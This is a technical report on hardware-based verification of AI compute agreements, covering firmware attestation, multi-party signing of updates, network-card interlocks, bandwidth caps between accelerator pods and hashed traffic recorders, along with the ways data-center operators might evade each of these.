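Attestation identifies the firmware but doesn't establish whether it is secure. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OCP set up a review program, S.A.F.E., to help with this. Approved outside firms evaluate a manufacturer's security and issue endorsements that others can verify, according to Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*. CHIPS Alliance lists Caliptra's hardware code, permanent startup code and firmware as S.A.F.E.-audited. Outside reviews of Caliptra had begun earlier, when Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to assess version 0.9, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023).

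These reviews help buyers judge whether an attacker could take over their equipment. A verifier would also want to know whether the buyer could make the firmware give false reports, and would probably want to choose the reviewer.

Firmware updates complicate the reviews because manufacturers sign BMC firmware as one block, and any change alters the measurement of the whole. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a proposal by engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense to measure each software package separately and list the packages in a public log. A regulator could then confirm that the governance agent was unchanged after an operator updated the fan-control software.

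### What the signature leaves open

If a technician takes a control board out of a server and powers it on a workbench, the board still has its keys and approved firmware, so it can answer SPDM challenges correctly. Meanwhile, the accelerators it used to manage may be running under another board. The root of trust would not detect that they were missing, although the agent would unless the technician fed it false readings.

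The signature proves the identity and firmware of one device. A root of trust inside the accelerator would at least prove that a genuine accelerator had answered, but not what it was computing. Nvidia is extending attestation from single accelerators to whole Vera Rubin racks, according to the program of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). That would cover many more devices, but still only their firmware and settings. Measurements are also taken when the firmware loads, so they don't change if an attacker later uses a bug to take over a running program.

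Caliptra's specification doesn't cover every attack available to an operator with a laboratory. Attacks that open the chip's package are out of scope, and the specification strongly recommends but doesn't require countermeasures against attacks such as voltage glitching. CHIPS Alliance concedes that "a physical adversary can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities". This matters little to a company protecting its own servers, which has no reason to sabotage its own updates, but an operator subject to an unwelcome rule might do so.

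### Whose keys the hardware obeys

These designs protect the server's owner, the party that governance has to restrain. Caliptra requires both the manufacturer and the owner to sign its firmware, so either can block an update. The simplest adaptation would be to make the verifier the "owner" by storing a hash of the verifier's public key in the chip's fuses. Caliptra would then reject firmware that the verifier had not signed.

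Those fuses are optional, though. Without them, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image at each cold start. An operator could take ordinary firmware signed by the manufacturer, replace the verifier's signature with its own, and run it. Caliptra would not prevent this, but the next attestation would reveal the change because the certificates include the owner's key. Version 2.1 also supports ownership transfers, and a verifier would have to make sure the operator couldn't use that feature to become the owner again.

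Identity certificates let a verifier recognize a device but not control its firmware. BlueField-3 keeps Nvidia's certificates in its first slot and lets customers add their own in others, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. CHIPS Alliance expects SPDM 1.5 to include a common method for operators and their tenants to add their own certificates to equipment from any manufacturer. The latest version of SPDM in October 2025 was 1.4, according to DMTF (2025).

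A regulator or international inspectorate could enroll devices the same way. It would still need Nvidia's certificates to recognize each device the first time, but after that it would depend less on Nvidia's certificate authority, which another state may not trust. Inspectors should probably enroll devices in person, because an attacker who had stolen a chip's factory secret could register a false identity remotely. They could also fill both of Caliptra's randomness slots so that the operator can't use one to change the local identity.

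### Approval by three of five

If one verifier held the only governance key, it could install firmware that shut down every server under its control. Petrie and Aarne would instead require approval from k of n named parties. In their procedure, the device computes a hash of the new firmware and checks each signature against its list of public keys. It ignores unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts the update once it counts k valid signatures.

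Suppose the five key holders are the operator, its government, the chip's manufacturer, a foreign government and an international inspectorate, and any three can approve an update. The operator and its government then can't weaken the rules without a third holder's approval, nor can the foreign government and the inspectorate shut down the servers. If these two pairs disagree, the manufacturer has the deciding vote, which another state might find hard to accept if the manufacturer is American.

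The choice of k must also balance the risk of stolen keys against the risk of blocked updates. For illustration, the table uses a 5 percent chance that each key is stolen and a 10 percent chance that each holder cannot or will not sign, with all these events independent.

| Signatures required | Refusals that block an update | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that a needed update fails |
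|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 8% |

The real risks are probably higher, because allied governments might refuse together and one flaw in a common signing device could expose several keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest a higher threshold for replacing the whole system than for changing a setting within an agreed range. Changes to the list of key holders should need an especially high threshold, because otherwise any three holders could vote to remove the other two.

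They also consider a permanent minimum version of the rules, which would slow the accelerators but which nobody could revoke. An operator could fall back on it if a hostile coalition tried to shut down its servers. But if that version had a security flaw, the key holders couldn't fix it without the operator's cooperation.

Even with voting, three key holders could secretly sign a weaker version of the firmware for a friendly operator. A signature proves that a party signed an update, but proving that it never signed another would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. A public log could help if devices refused firmware that wasn't on it.

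### The case for open designs

Key holders who don't trust each other will want to inspect the device that counts their votes. Petrie and Aarne recommend publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using FPGAs, whose regular structure may make them easier to inspect, or running the same program on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) describes a fully open control board with an FPGA, which could be a starting point for such a device.

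The security of an open design also depends on how the chips are made. Caliptra's specification leaves much of the physical implementation to each chipmaker and urges manufacturers to consider whether someone could put the same secret into several chips or leak it. Inspectors would need access to the stage of production where secrets are put into chips, because the published code wouldn't show whether a secret had been copied.

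AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decide major technical issues in Caliptra's design by a three-quarters vote. A rule on AI computing would affect all four, since Google and Microsoft run some of the world's largest AI data centers and AMD and Nvidia sell accelerators. Regulators have no vote, though anyone can contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip.

### A board that is easy to remove

Technicians remove a control board by turning off the server, disconnecting the cables, removing the rear cover and lifting out the board, according to Lenovo's *Remove the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)*. If each swap took 15 minutes, ten technicians could fit governance boards in 2,000 servers in about 50 hours of work each, and could put the old boards back in the same time.

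A BMC soldered to the motherboard would be harder for an operator to remove, but also harder for a verifier to install. If the verifier uses a plug-in board instead, it needs some way to tie that board to the accelerators, so that they don't run normally if the operator replaces it. The verifier could collect the original boards when it installs its own, but an operator whose servers take standard-size boards could order more from a supplier such as Flex.

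## Network cards and data processing units as control points

A network card is harder to avoid than a control board, because it sits on the data path between racks. Cloud companies already use such cards to keep the software on their servers from controlling the network. They built this separation to restrict their customers. A governance program could use it too, but would need it to restrict the companies themselves.

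### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives some customers full control of a server's main processors. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains how it keeps those customers out of its network. Customers' programs run on the server's main board. One or more Nitro cards, each with its own processor and firmware, connect to that board over PCIe and handle all networking and storage, so programs on the main board can communicate outside the server only through these cards.

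In a Nitro server, the main card controls the host, whereas in an ordinary server the host CPU configures the network card. When the server starts, a security chip on the main board holds the CPUs and the BMC in reset while the card checks its own firmware and then theirs. Once the server is running, the same chip stops the CPUs from rewriting firmware.

The cards also encrypt traffic between servers, with keys that neither customers nor AWS staff can read. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that nobody can log in to a Nitro host and cites a 2023 NCC Group review that supported AWS's security claims. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro components never open outgoing connections and only respond to commands. Under this rule, a governance agent on a Nitro card couldn't request a license, so the regulator's licenses would have to arrive as commands.

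These protections guard against customers and individual employees, but AWS as a company still writes the firmware and signs the updates, which it can install while customers' programs are running. AWS could therefore easily retrofit its servers with a governance agent without sending out a technician. It could remove the agent just as easily, unless a verifier also had to approve each update.

Nitro cards also work in Nvidia's newest racks. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) announced on December 1, 2026 that AWS customers could rent Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that their networking uses the seventh-generation Nitro card. This is good evidence that another company's card can carry training traffic in an Nvidia rack, although AWS had Nvidia's support and the maker of a governance card might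 not. The new card handles up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous one, so a governance card fast enough for one generation could be far too slow for the next.

### BlueField and the mode that locks out the host

Nvidia sells its own DPU, BlueField, to any operator. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards. One is NIC mode, in which the card works as an ordinary network card and, on BlueField-3, its Arm processors are off. Another is DPU mode, in which those processors run a virtual switch that manages all traffic to and from the host. The virtual switch examines the first packet of a new connection and can then set a rule in the card's hardware so later packets pass at full speed.

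At startup, the host has no network access until the virtual switch has loaded its rules. This is useful for governance because the server stays disconnected if loading fails. An agent built into the virtual switch could block unapproved connections from the first packet.

In plain DPU mode, the host's administrator can still update the card's firmware or change its mode. The third mode, Zero Trust, prevents both. The host can't install firmware on the card, take ownership of its ports, read its hardware counters or switch these restrictions off.

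However, anyone who controls the card's Arm processors can turn off Zero Trust mode's restrictions with one command. An administrator can also turn them off through the card's own BMC and then power-cycle the card. In a cloud data center, the people with this access work for the operator. Zero Trust mode therefore protects the operator from its customers but does very little for a verifier. To change that, Nvidia would have to require the verifier's signature before the card could leave the mode.

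A verifier could check the card remotely. Converge Digest lists a hardware root of trust, encrypted firmware updates and SPDM attestation among the features of the current card, BlueField-4. But approved firmware can run with Zero Trust mode on or off, so the signed attestation report would have to include the mode as well as the firmware version.

### Which card carries the training traffic

In an NVL72 rack, BlueField connects each compute tray to storage, users and the internet. Nvidia's ConnectX cards carry the data that accelerators in different racks exchange during training. Nvidia's figures for Vera Rubin show that a governance agent that controlled only BlueField would miss most of the traffic.

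| | BlueField-4 | ConnectX-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Storage, users and internet | Training data between racks |
| Bandwidth per compute tray | 0.8 Tb/s | 6.4 Tb/s |
| What developers can program | Complete programs on a 64-core processor, and rules for handling packets | Mainly how the card handles data passing through it |
| Possible governance task | Run the agent and set the rules | Block, count or encrypt traffic |

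ConnectX-9 has encryption hardware and development kits for customizing how it moves data, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU*. A large program that stores logs, checks licenses and communicates with a regulator would fit better on BlueField-4 than on ConnectX-9.

In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, a system called Astra gives the BlueField-4 data processing unit a dedicated link to each ConnectX-9 network card. Nvidia says BlueField uses these links to configure and monitor the network cards without going through the host CPU. Customers can send training data through ConnectX-9 but can't change its settings. The cloud provider sends its rules through BlueField's separate management port, and ConnectX-9 enforces them at full speed.

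A regulator could use the same design to limit which machines communicate. The agent on BlueField-4 would hold the list of approved connections, and ConnectX-9 would block any others. The agent couldn't inspect all the data because BlueField-4 has only an eighth of the bandwidth of the ConnectX cards in its tray. It would have to rely on the cards' counters and perhaps small samples of the data.

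Older clusters can't simply add Astra, because NVIDIA offers it only in "select" Rubin systems with ConnectX-9 cards. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* tool can lock out the host only on BlueField devices. In an H100 or GB200 cluster, the ConnectX cards that carry training data would therefore need new firmware or replacement.

### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious use of the network card. They call a control on the accelerator's data path an interlock. In the full design, a sealed enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the interlock, and everything that enters or leaves must go through the interlock.

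Incoming data and instructions first go into a buffer, a small temporary memory that the guarantee processor can read. The processor checks whether they came from an approved device, whether anyone altered them on the way and whether the rules allow them. The interlock then passes them to the accelerator. Results leave by the same route, and the interlock encrypts them so that only approved devices can read them.

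This design does not require the verifier to trust the accelerator or understand how it works inside, so it could suit chips from several companies, including companies that won't share their designs. But the interlock must keep up with all the traffic to avoid slowing the accelerator, whereas a device that only takes measurements can fall behind without slowing it.

An interlock on a network card would not receive the instructions that the host CPU sends to an accelerator over PCIe, or the data that nearby accelerators send it over NVLink. One way around this would be to seal a whole rack inside an enclosure, so that all network traffic in or out had to pass through the cards. Technicians would then have to open the enclosure for repairs, or the rack would need spare accelerators.

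Petrie and Aarne want a card that encrypts at least 800 gigabits per second, and preferably 1,600. It should also store months of logs and have about 1/192 of a Blackwell accelerator's computing power, enough to repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations. They estimate that studying whether existing cards could do this would take two to four person-years, and that designing an open processor for future cards would take 10 to 40.

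*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a more cautious assessment of intercepting data between accelerators. It says the strongest versions will probably need redesigned hardware next to the chip. It also lists as a basic unsolved problem how to confirm from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared.

### Limiting a cluster by controlling its keys

An interlock does not have to interpret the data to limit the size of a cluster. It can control who is able to read it. Petrie and Aarne set out a seven-step procedure, in which each device below would be a network card with a guarantee processor:

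1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using a unique ID for each.
2. Each device makes a list of the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It sends this list to an outside governance service, which returns a certificate of approval and the receivers' public keys.
4. The device generates a random session key and loads it into its encryption hardware.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved receiver's public key and sends out the results.
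6. The receivers decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. They load the key into their own hardware and use it to decrypt the sender's data.

The limit applies at the third step. Suppose an operator has permission to link 1,000 accelerators and tries to add another. The governance service refuses the request, so the other devices never send the new one their session keys. The operator can still connect the cable, but the new device cannot read the data it receives.

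The service can also limit bandwidth or set an expiry date, which would turn the approval into a license for the connection. In another version of the third step, devices look up the public keys in a local table instead of contacting the service. This suits isolated clusters, but it gives the regulator no record of the cluster and no chance to refuse a connection.

O'Gara and colleagues compare an adjustable cap of this kind with a "fixed set", in which the manufacturer permanently decides which chips may communicate. A fixed set needs no later approvals, but it makes broken parts difficult to replace, which matters in large clusters because hardware fails often. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Under an adjustable cap, the governance service would need to approve replacement parts quickly, perhaps automatically,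 to avoid prolonging the interruptions.

Accelerators often send the same data to many others, so each sender saves work by using one session key for all its receivers. But an attacker who extracted the keys from one card could then read everything that card's senders transmitted to any receiver, and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that never leaves the device. The signatures would expose forgeries but wouldn't prevent the attacker from reading the data.

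A few compromised cards could also defeat the size limit. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards receive information only about devices directly connected to them. An operator could set up several clusters, each within the limit, and use compromised devices to pass data between them. The clusters would train copies of the same model on different data and regularly exchange averaged gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model.

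A bridge between clusters might not need many network cards. Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, so a full set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. One card running at 400 gigabits per second could send that to another cluster in about 16 seconds, and ten cards could do it in less than two. An operator with sixteen clusters of 1,000 accelerators might need to compromise only a few hundred cards to combine them into a cluster as large as Meta's, whereas it would have to tamper with all 16,000 accelerators to defeat a license on each one.

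### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne reach their low estimates for encryption by comparing the operations it needs with the total an H100 can perform. They assume AES-256, a standard cipher that scrambles data in 14 rounds. Each round takes roughly four operations per byte, so encryption takes about 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data brings the total to 75.

```
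NVLink:  900 × 10^9 bytes/s × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15 operations/s) ≈ 3%
PCIe:    128 × 10^9 bytes/s × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15 operations/s) ≈ 0.5%
```

The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the H100's memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second, but the stated result of half a percent is correct for PCIe's bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second.

The calculation assumes the accelerator does the encryption. A network card with its own encryption hardware would take over this work, and the accelerator would lose almost no computing power. The hardware can also prepare much of the encryption before the data arrives, so it adds very little delay.

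Petrie and Aarne describe a less demanding check for cards that can't encrypt everything. The sender attaches a signature to every block of data but makes only some of the signatures real, following a secret schedule it shares with the receiver. The receiver checks a random selection of the real ones. If it checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters a single block has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. With 500 altered blocks, the chance falls below 1 percent.

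This method can catch persistent tampering, but it leaves the data readable. An unapproved accelerator could read the data without a key, so the card would no longer control which devices receive it.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

Some rules depend on how much computation went into a model, regardless of cluster size. This is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An operator could evade a simple count by splitting one training run into several and declaring them unrelated. Petrie and Aarne propose preventing this by attaching a record of past computation to the data.

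Before a job starts, the operator turns each accelerator off long enough to erase its memory. The interlock gives the accelerator a new session ID and sets its operation count to zero. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its complete log, which lists every accelerator whose work could have influenced that data and how many operations each has performed. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If an accelerator is already listed, the interlock keeps the higher count.

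The log has a separate entry for each accelerator because a single total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

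Each entry needs 16 bytes for the ID and 12 for the count, so a log of a million accelerators would take up about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. They consider this insignificant because accelerators typically exchange gigabytes. The log would add 3 percent to a one-gigabyte message, but it would make a one-megabyte message about 30 times as large. Clusters that send many small messages would probably need a shorter log, for example one with a single entry for each group of accelerators.

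The log also has to cover data from outside the cluster, since an operator could save a half-trained model, restart the accelerators and load the model again as "new" data. The interlock would record a hash of all this data. An auditor could then inspect the data, or the rules could require it to be several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10^27 operations in stages would take at least 30 months.

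The count itself has two weak points. The method assumes that the interlock can find out how many operations its own accelerator has performed, but a network card cannot measure this directly. It would need the accelerator's internal counters, a record of its instructions or an estimate based on power use. The log also leaves out work done by other accelerators if they never send the results. If a developer generates thousands of practice answers and trains only on the best, the log might miss the work spent on the rest.

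### Work that never reaches the network card

The main gap in any control on network cards is still the scale-up network, which lets the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 do considerable computation together.

A GB200 rack performs about 180 petaFLOP/s, or 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training uses only part of this capacity. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the rack would perform:

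```
1.8 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 operations
```

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The rack's total is about one-eighteenth of that, and the rack would need almost four and a half years to reach the threshold. Haranas reports that AWS expects Vera Rubin racks to train models nearly twice as fast as the previous generation. Even at double the speed, a single rack would need more than two years.

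A developer that wanted to cross the EU threshold within a few months would therefore need many racks and a network between them. Even some much smaller clusters would be hard to replace with one rack. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 accelerators in 56 days. About eleven GB200 racks have the same nominal computing power, so a single rack would take roughly 21 months to do the same training.

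Controls on network cards are much less useful for rules about smaller jobs. Once a company has a finished model, one rack may be enough to run it or train it further for a specific purpose, including a dangerous one. If a regulator set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a single GB200 rack could exceed it in 16 days.

The rack would still need to receive its training data, normally through a BlueField card, which could record large transfers, including the export of a finished model. But compute trays have their own drives, and a technician could use them to carry data in and out by hand. Closing this gap would require controls inside the rack, such as in the NVLink switches.

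The gap also affects the FLOP counter, because data that crosses NVLink carries no log. The simplest correction would be to treat the whole rack as one source and add up the work of all 72 accelerators. This would sometimes attribute one job's work to another, but it would prevent an operator from using NVLink to hide computation. It would also require a reliable count from every accelerator in the rack.

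Operators could also get around a control that covers only the ConnectX cards by sending training data through BlueField and the storage network. This would be slower, since BlueField-4 has an eighth of the bandwidth, but it might be fast enough for clusters that exchange gradients only occasionally. The verifier would need to control both types of card and make sure that the operator hadn't replaced any of them with an ordinary card.

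### Reading the accelerator's memory

Reading the accelerator's memory over PCIe would recover some of the missing detail. Petrie and Aarne propose using these reads to check a developer's account of its work. The developer's software would declare each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, and where in memory it stored the result. The card would read a small part of the inputs and the result, repeat that part of the calculation and compare the answers.

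Even short descriptions add up in a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne guess that an accelerator might run ten programs a second and that each would take a kilobyte to describe. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of records every second. Each card would have to check only part of the record, since none could store all of it for long.

PCIe is also too slow for a complete check. Copying all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory at PCIe's 64 gigabytes per second in one direction would take more than a second. The accelerator could overwrite the whole memory more than 40 times in that time. A full copy would mix data from different moments unless the accelerator paused, so the card would have to take small samples at well-chosen times.

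The more serious weakness is that the operator may be able to fake these readings, for example by placing a device between the card and the accelerator that returns numbers from a harmless job. The server's software also controls which parts of the memory the card can access.

An attacker might find it difficult to fake the readings consistently. If the card encrypts and records the network traffic itself, the false memory contents would have to match the data that the accelerator sent and received. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard that would be. The check is weakest for jobs that stay inside one rack, which need it most, because the card would have almost no network traffic to compare with the memory.

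## Switches and network taps at cluster level

A network card sits in one server, but the switches, cables and routers beyond it carry traffic for many servers. A verifier working at this level would have fewer devices to install and guard. It could limit how fast groups of accelerators exchange data, making large training runs too slow to be worthwhile. It could also record the traffic and later check it against the work the operator declared.

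### Fast groups with slow links between them

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes dividing a cluster into pods of about 128 accelerators. Inside a pod, the accelerators keep their normal links of 400 gigabits per second or more. The link between a pod and everything else carries only about 1 megabit per second. A physical switch on the networking equipment selects the slow or the normal speed. Inspectors check its position with the help of security cameras, without needing to see the operator's code, data or models.

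Scher and Thiergart's pods are a retrofit version of the manufacturer's fixed set. In the fixed set that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a root of trust would detect new firmware or extra chips and then disable the hardware. The pods work with accelerators already in use, but they need regular inspections instead of a root of trust.

The slow link also has to be the only link out of the pod, because an operator could otherwise send data from an accelerator over PCIe to the host CPU and on to another pod. The limit must cover every port on the server, even the BMC's, which on a DGX H100 is a thousand times faster than the cap. A hidden radio running at about 500 megabits per second, as fast as a 5G phone, could be enough to join a training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

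A switch can limit the speed of its own ports but, like a network card, can't count the accelerators in the whole cluster. Cluster-management software can map the whole network, but the operator runs it and might falsify the map, so inspectors would probably have to trace the cables.

### Why training needs faster links than serving users

Pods that train copies of one model on different data normally exchange gradients after every step. For Llama 3, that means about 810 gigabytes in each direction every 6.2 seconds.

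A pod that answers users' questions only has to receive and send text. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in Llama 3's vocabulary. Scher and Thiergart start from Meta's figure of 5,000 incoming tokens per second on 16 accelerators and scale it up to a pod of 128:

```
Training:       810 GB / 6.2 s                     ≈ 131 GB/s
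Serving users:  5,000 tokens/s × 8 × 17 bits       ≈ 85 KB/s
```

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth, which leaves a lot of room to set a cap between the two.

Pods could also divide the model itself, with each pod computing a few layers and passing its results to the next. This needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients, but still more than the slow link can carry. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods training a model designed for this purpose would process 12.5 tokens per second. Even if they were a hundred times faster, they would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's cluster when it trained Llama 3.

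The cap would inconvenience honest operators too. Loading Llama 3 into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow normal speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could use these windows to exchange gradients, but pods training at Llama 3's pace would take almost 28,000 steps between windows, far more than the 500-step gaps with which a small model trained about as well as usual in an experiment they cite. Models that produce images or video might need more bandwidth than the cap allows, in which case they would need pods with a higher limit and closer oversight.

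The size of a pod also needs updating. One GB200 rack has roughly the nominal computing power of 180 H100s, which is already more than the proposed pod has. A limit based on computing power would need updating less often than one based on the number of chips.

### Training methods that communicate less

The gap in network traffic between training and serving users depends on how often pods exchange gradients. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) makes these exchanges much rarer. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for H steps, then sends how far its copy has moved from the shared starting point to a central program. The program averages these changes, applies them to the shared model and sends out the result. This cuts total traffic by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, which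 also lowers peak traffic.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the need for groups to wait for each other. The central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so one group can stall while the others continue. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens this way, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The model averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for one trained the ordinary way. The method also let them combine different generations of chips in one run, which would help an operator assemble a cluster from leftover chips.

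Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of the model takes up 24 gigabytes. Sending it would take 96 seconds at 2 gigabits per second and more than two days at 1 megabit per second. A cap of a few gigabits per second is therefore already too weak to prevent such training, while a cap of 1 megabit per second still has some effect.

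Scher and Thiergart allowed for this when they chose their number by assuming that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each one to a hundredth of its size.

| Use of the link | Data rate per pod, each direction | Multiple of the 1 Mb/s cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | about 1 million |
| Training with rare, compressed exchanges | 13.1 MB/s | about 105 |
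| Serving text to users | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |

The margin between training and serving users thus shrinks from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150. Another hundredfold improvement would let pods train at close to normal speed under the cap, and the verifier couldn't lower the cap much without slowing ordinary service. The verifier could restore some of the margin by requiring operators to compress text, probably to less than one bit per token. Scher and Thiergart think training methods are unlikely to eliminate the margin completely, but they expect the cap to need changing over time.

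The present margin may be wider than the table suggests, because the assumed compression comes from experiments on adjusting finished models and may not work as well when training from scratch. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo's rare exchanges reduce communication but make the separate copies combine less well. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the time accelerators spend waiting on slow links, but its tests stop at models of about a billion parameters, far smaller than Llama 3. However, Douillard and colleagues find that their method performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow, so its results on small models may understate the threat.

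A change in how developers use computing power could weaken the cap more than better compression would. If most of a training run consisted of generating practice answers, pods could do that work separately and send out only text. This traffic would look like the traffic from serving users, and the cap would barely slow it.

Scher and Thiergart rate these limits as highly feasible and expect them to take less than two years to develop. The limits are also easy to reverse, since an operator can restore full speed by changing the equipment back. That might make states more willing to sign an agreement, but it gives the others little time to respond if one state withdraws.

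### A recorder at the edge of the data center

Recording traffic does not slow the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a Secure Gateway Device on every link between a data center and the outside world. Messages usually arrive encrypted, so the device sits just inside the point where the data center decrypts them. A large data center would use many of these devices, perhaps one for every few thousand accelerators.

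The device computes a hash of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the packets. The operator can't rewrite its records later because nobody can feasibly find different packets with the same hash.

An operator could also hide information outside the text of a message. For example, each connection has a port number, and choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device overwrites such fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the timing.

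Checking happens later, in a separate facility that both sides guard. The verifier picks a hash, and the operator sends the facility the questions and answers behind it. The facility reruns the model, rebuilds the packets and computes their hash. A match shows that the declared work could have produced that traffic. The verifier learns the result without reading the questions or answers.

Hashes can leak information if they cover too little text. A verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and compare the results with the hashes it receives. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialized chip could work out plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

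The operator has to store much more data than the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, and about 200 bytes of packaging around every token. That comes to 40 gigabytes per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. One hash per packet would add 200 petabytes for the verifier, but hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce that to 2 petabytes. These figures are upper limits, because compressing the data or packaging several tokens together would greatly reduce the storage needed.

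### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

A shared recording device would normally need a processor that both sides trust. Rival states would find this difficult, because either could have hidden a flaw in the processor during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side watch the other's processors. They use passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber into two copies. A splitter has no software or electronics, so neither side can reprogram it.

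The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. The operator might worry that this processor also sends out trade secrets, so a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything it transmits. The operator has the original messages and can compute the same hashes to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. The hashes then pass through a device belonging to the operator that sends them at regular intervals, which prevents the processor from signaling through small variations in timing. The verifier has its own splitter after that device and can check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

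Whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send a hidden message, so each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. Both sides know which numbers the device should use and can check its output through their splitters.

This removes the need for a jointly trusted processor, but both sides must still inspect the splitters and the cables between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a more conventional approach for its network taps, in which both sides agree on a simple open design, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. These checks are harder to do on complex chips, so Cankaya and colleagues have the stronger solution for this part of the problem.

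Nobody has yet built the complete device. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Hashing should not be an obstacle because, by their figures, part of one reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 gigabits per second that the 100,000 accelerators would send.

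### How many records to check

The verifier can't rerun everything, so it checks a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, one check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.001, k = 3,200:   1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 1 − 0.041 ≈ 96%
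```

The formula doesn't include the size of the data center, so for the same fraction of false records, 3,200 checks work as well for a million records as for a trillion.

| Share of records that are false | 320 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

However, a serious violation may involve a very small share of the records. Suppose an operator secretly trains a 1-terabyte model and sends it out disguised as ordinary answers. That is less than one part in a million of a year's traffic of 1,260 petabytes, so 3,200 checks would have about a 1 in 400 chance of catching it. Making 3,200 checks every day would raise the chance over the year to about 60 percent, and about 11,000 a day would bring it back to 96 percent.

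That many checks may be practical. If each hash covers 100 tokens, 11,000 checks involve about 1.1 million tokens, which the data center produces in less than a hundredth of a second. The facility would also have to process the earlier part of each conversation, but it could still be tiny compared with the data center.

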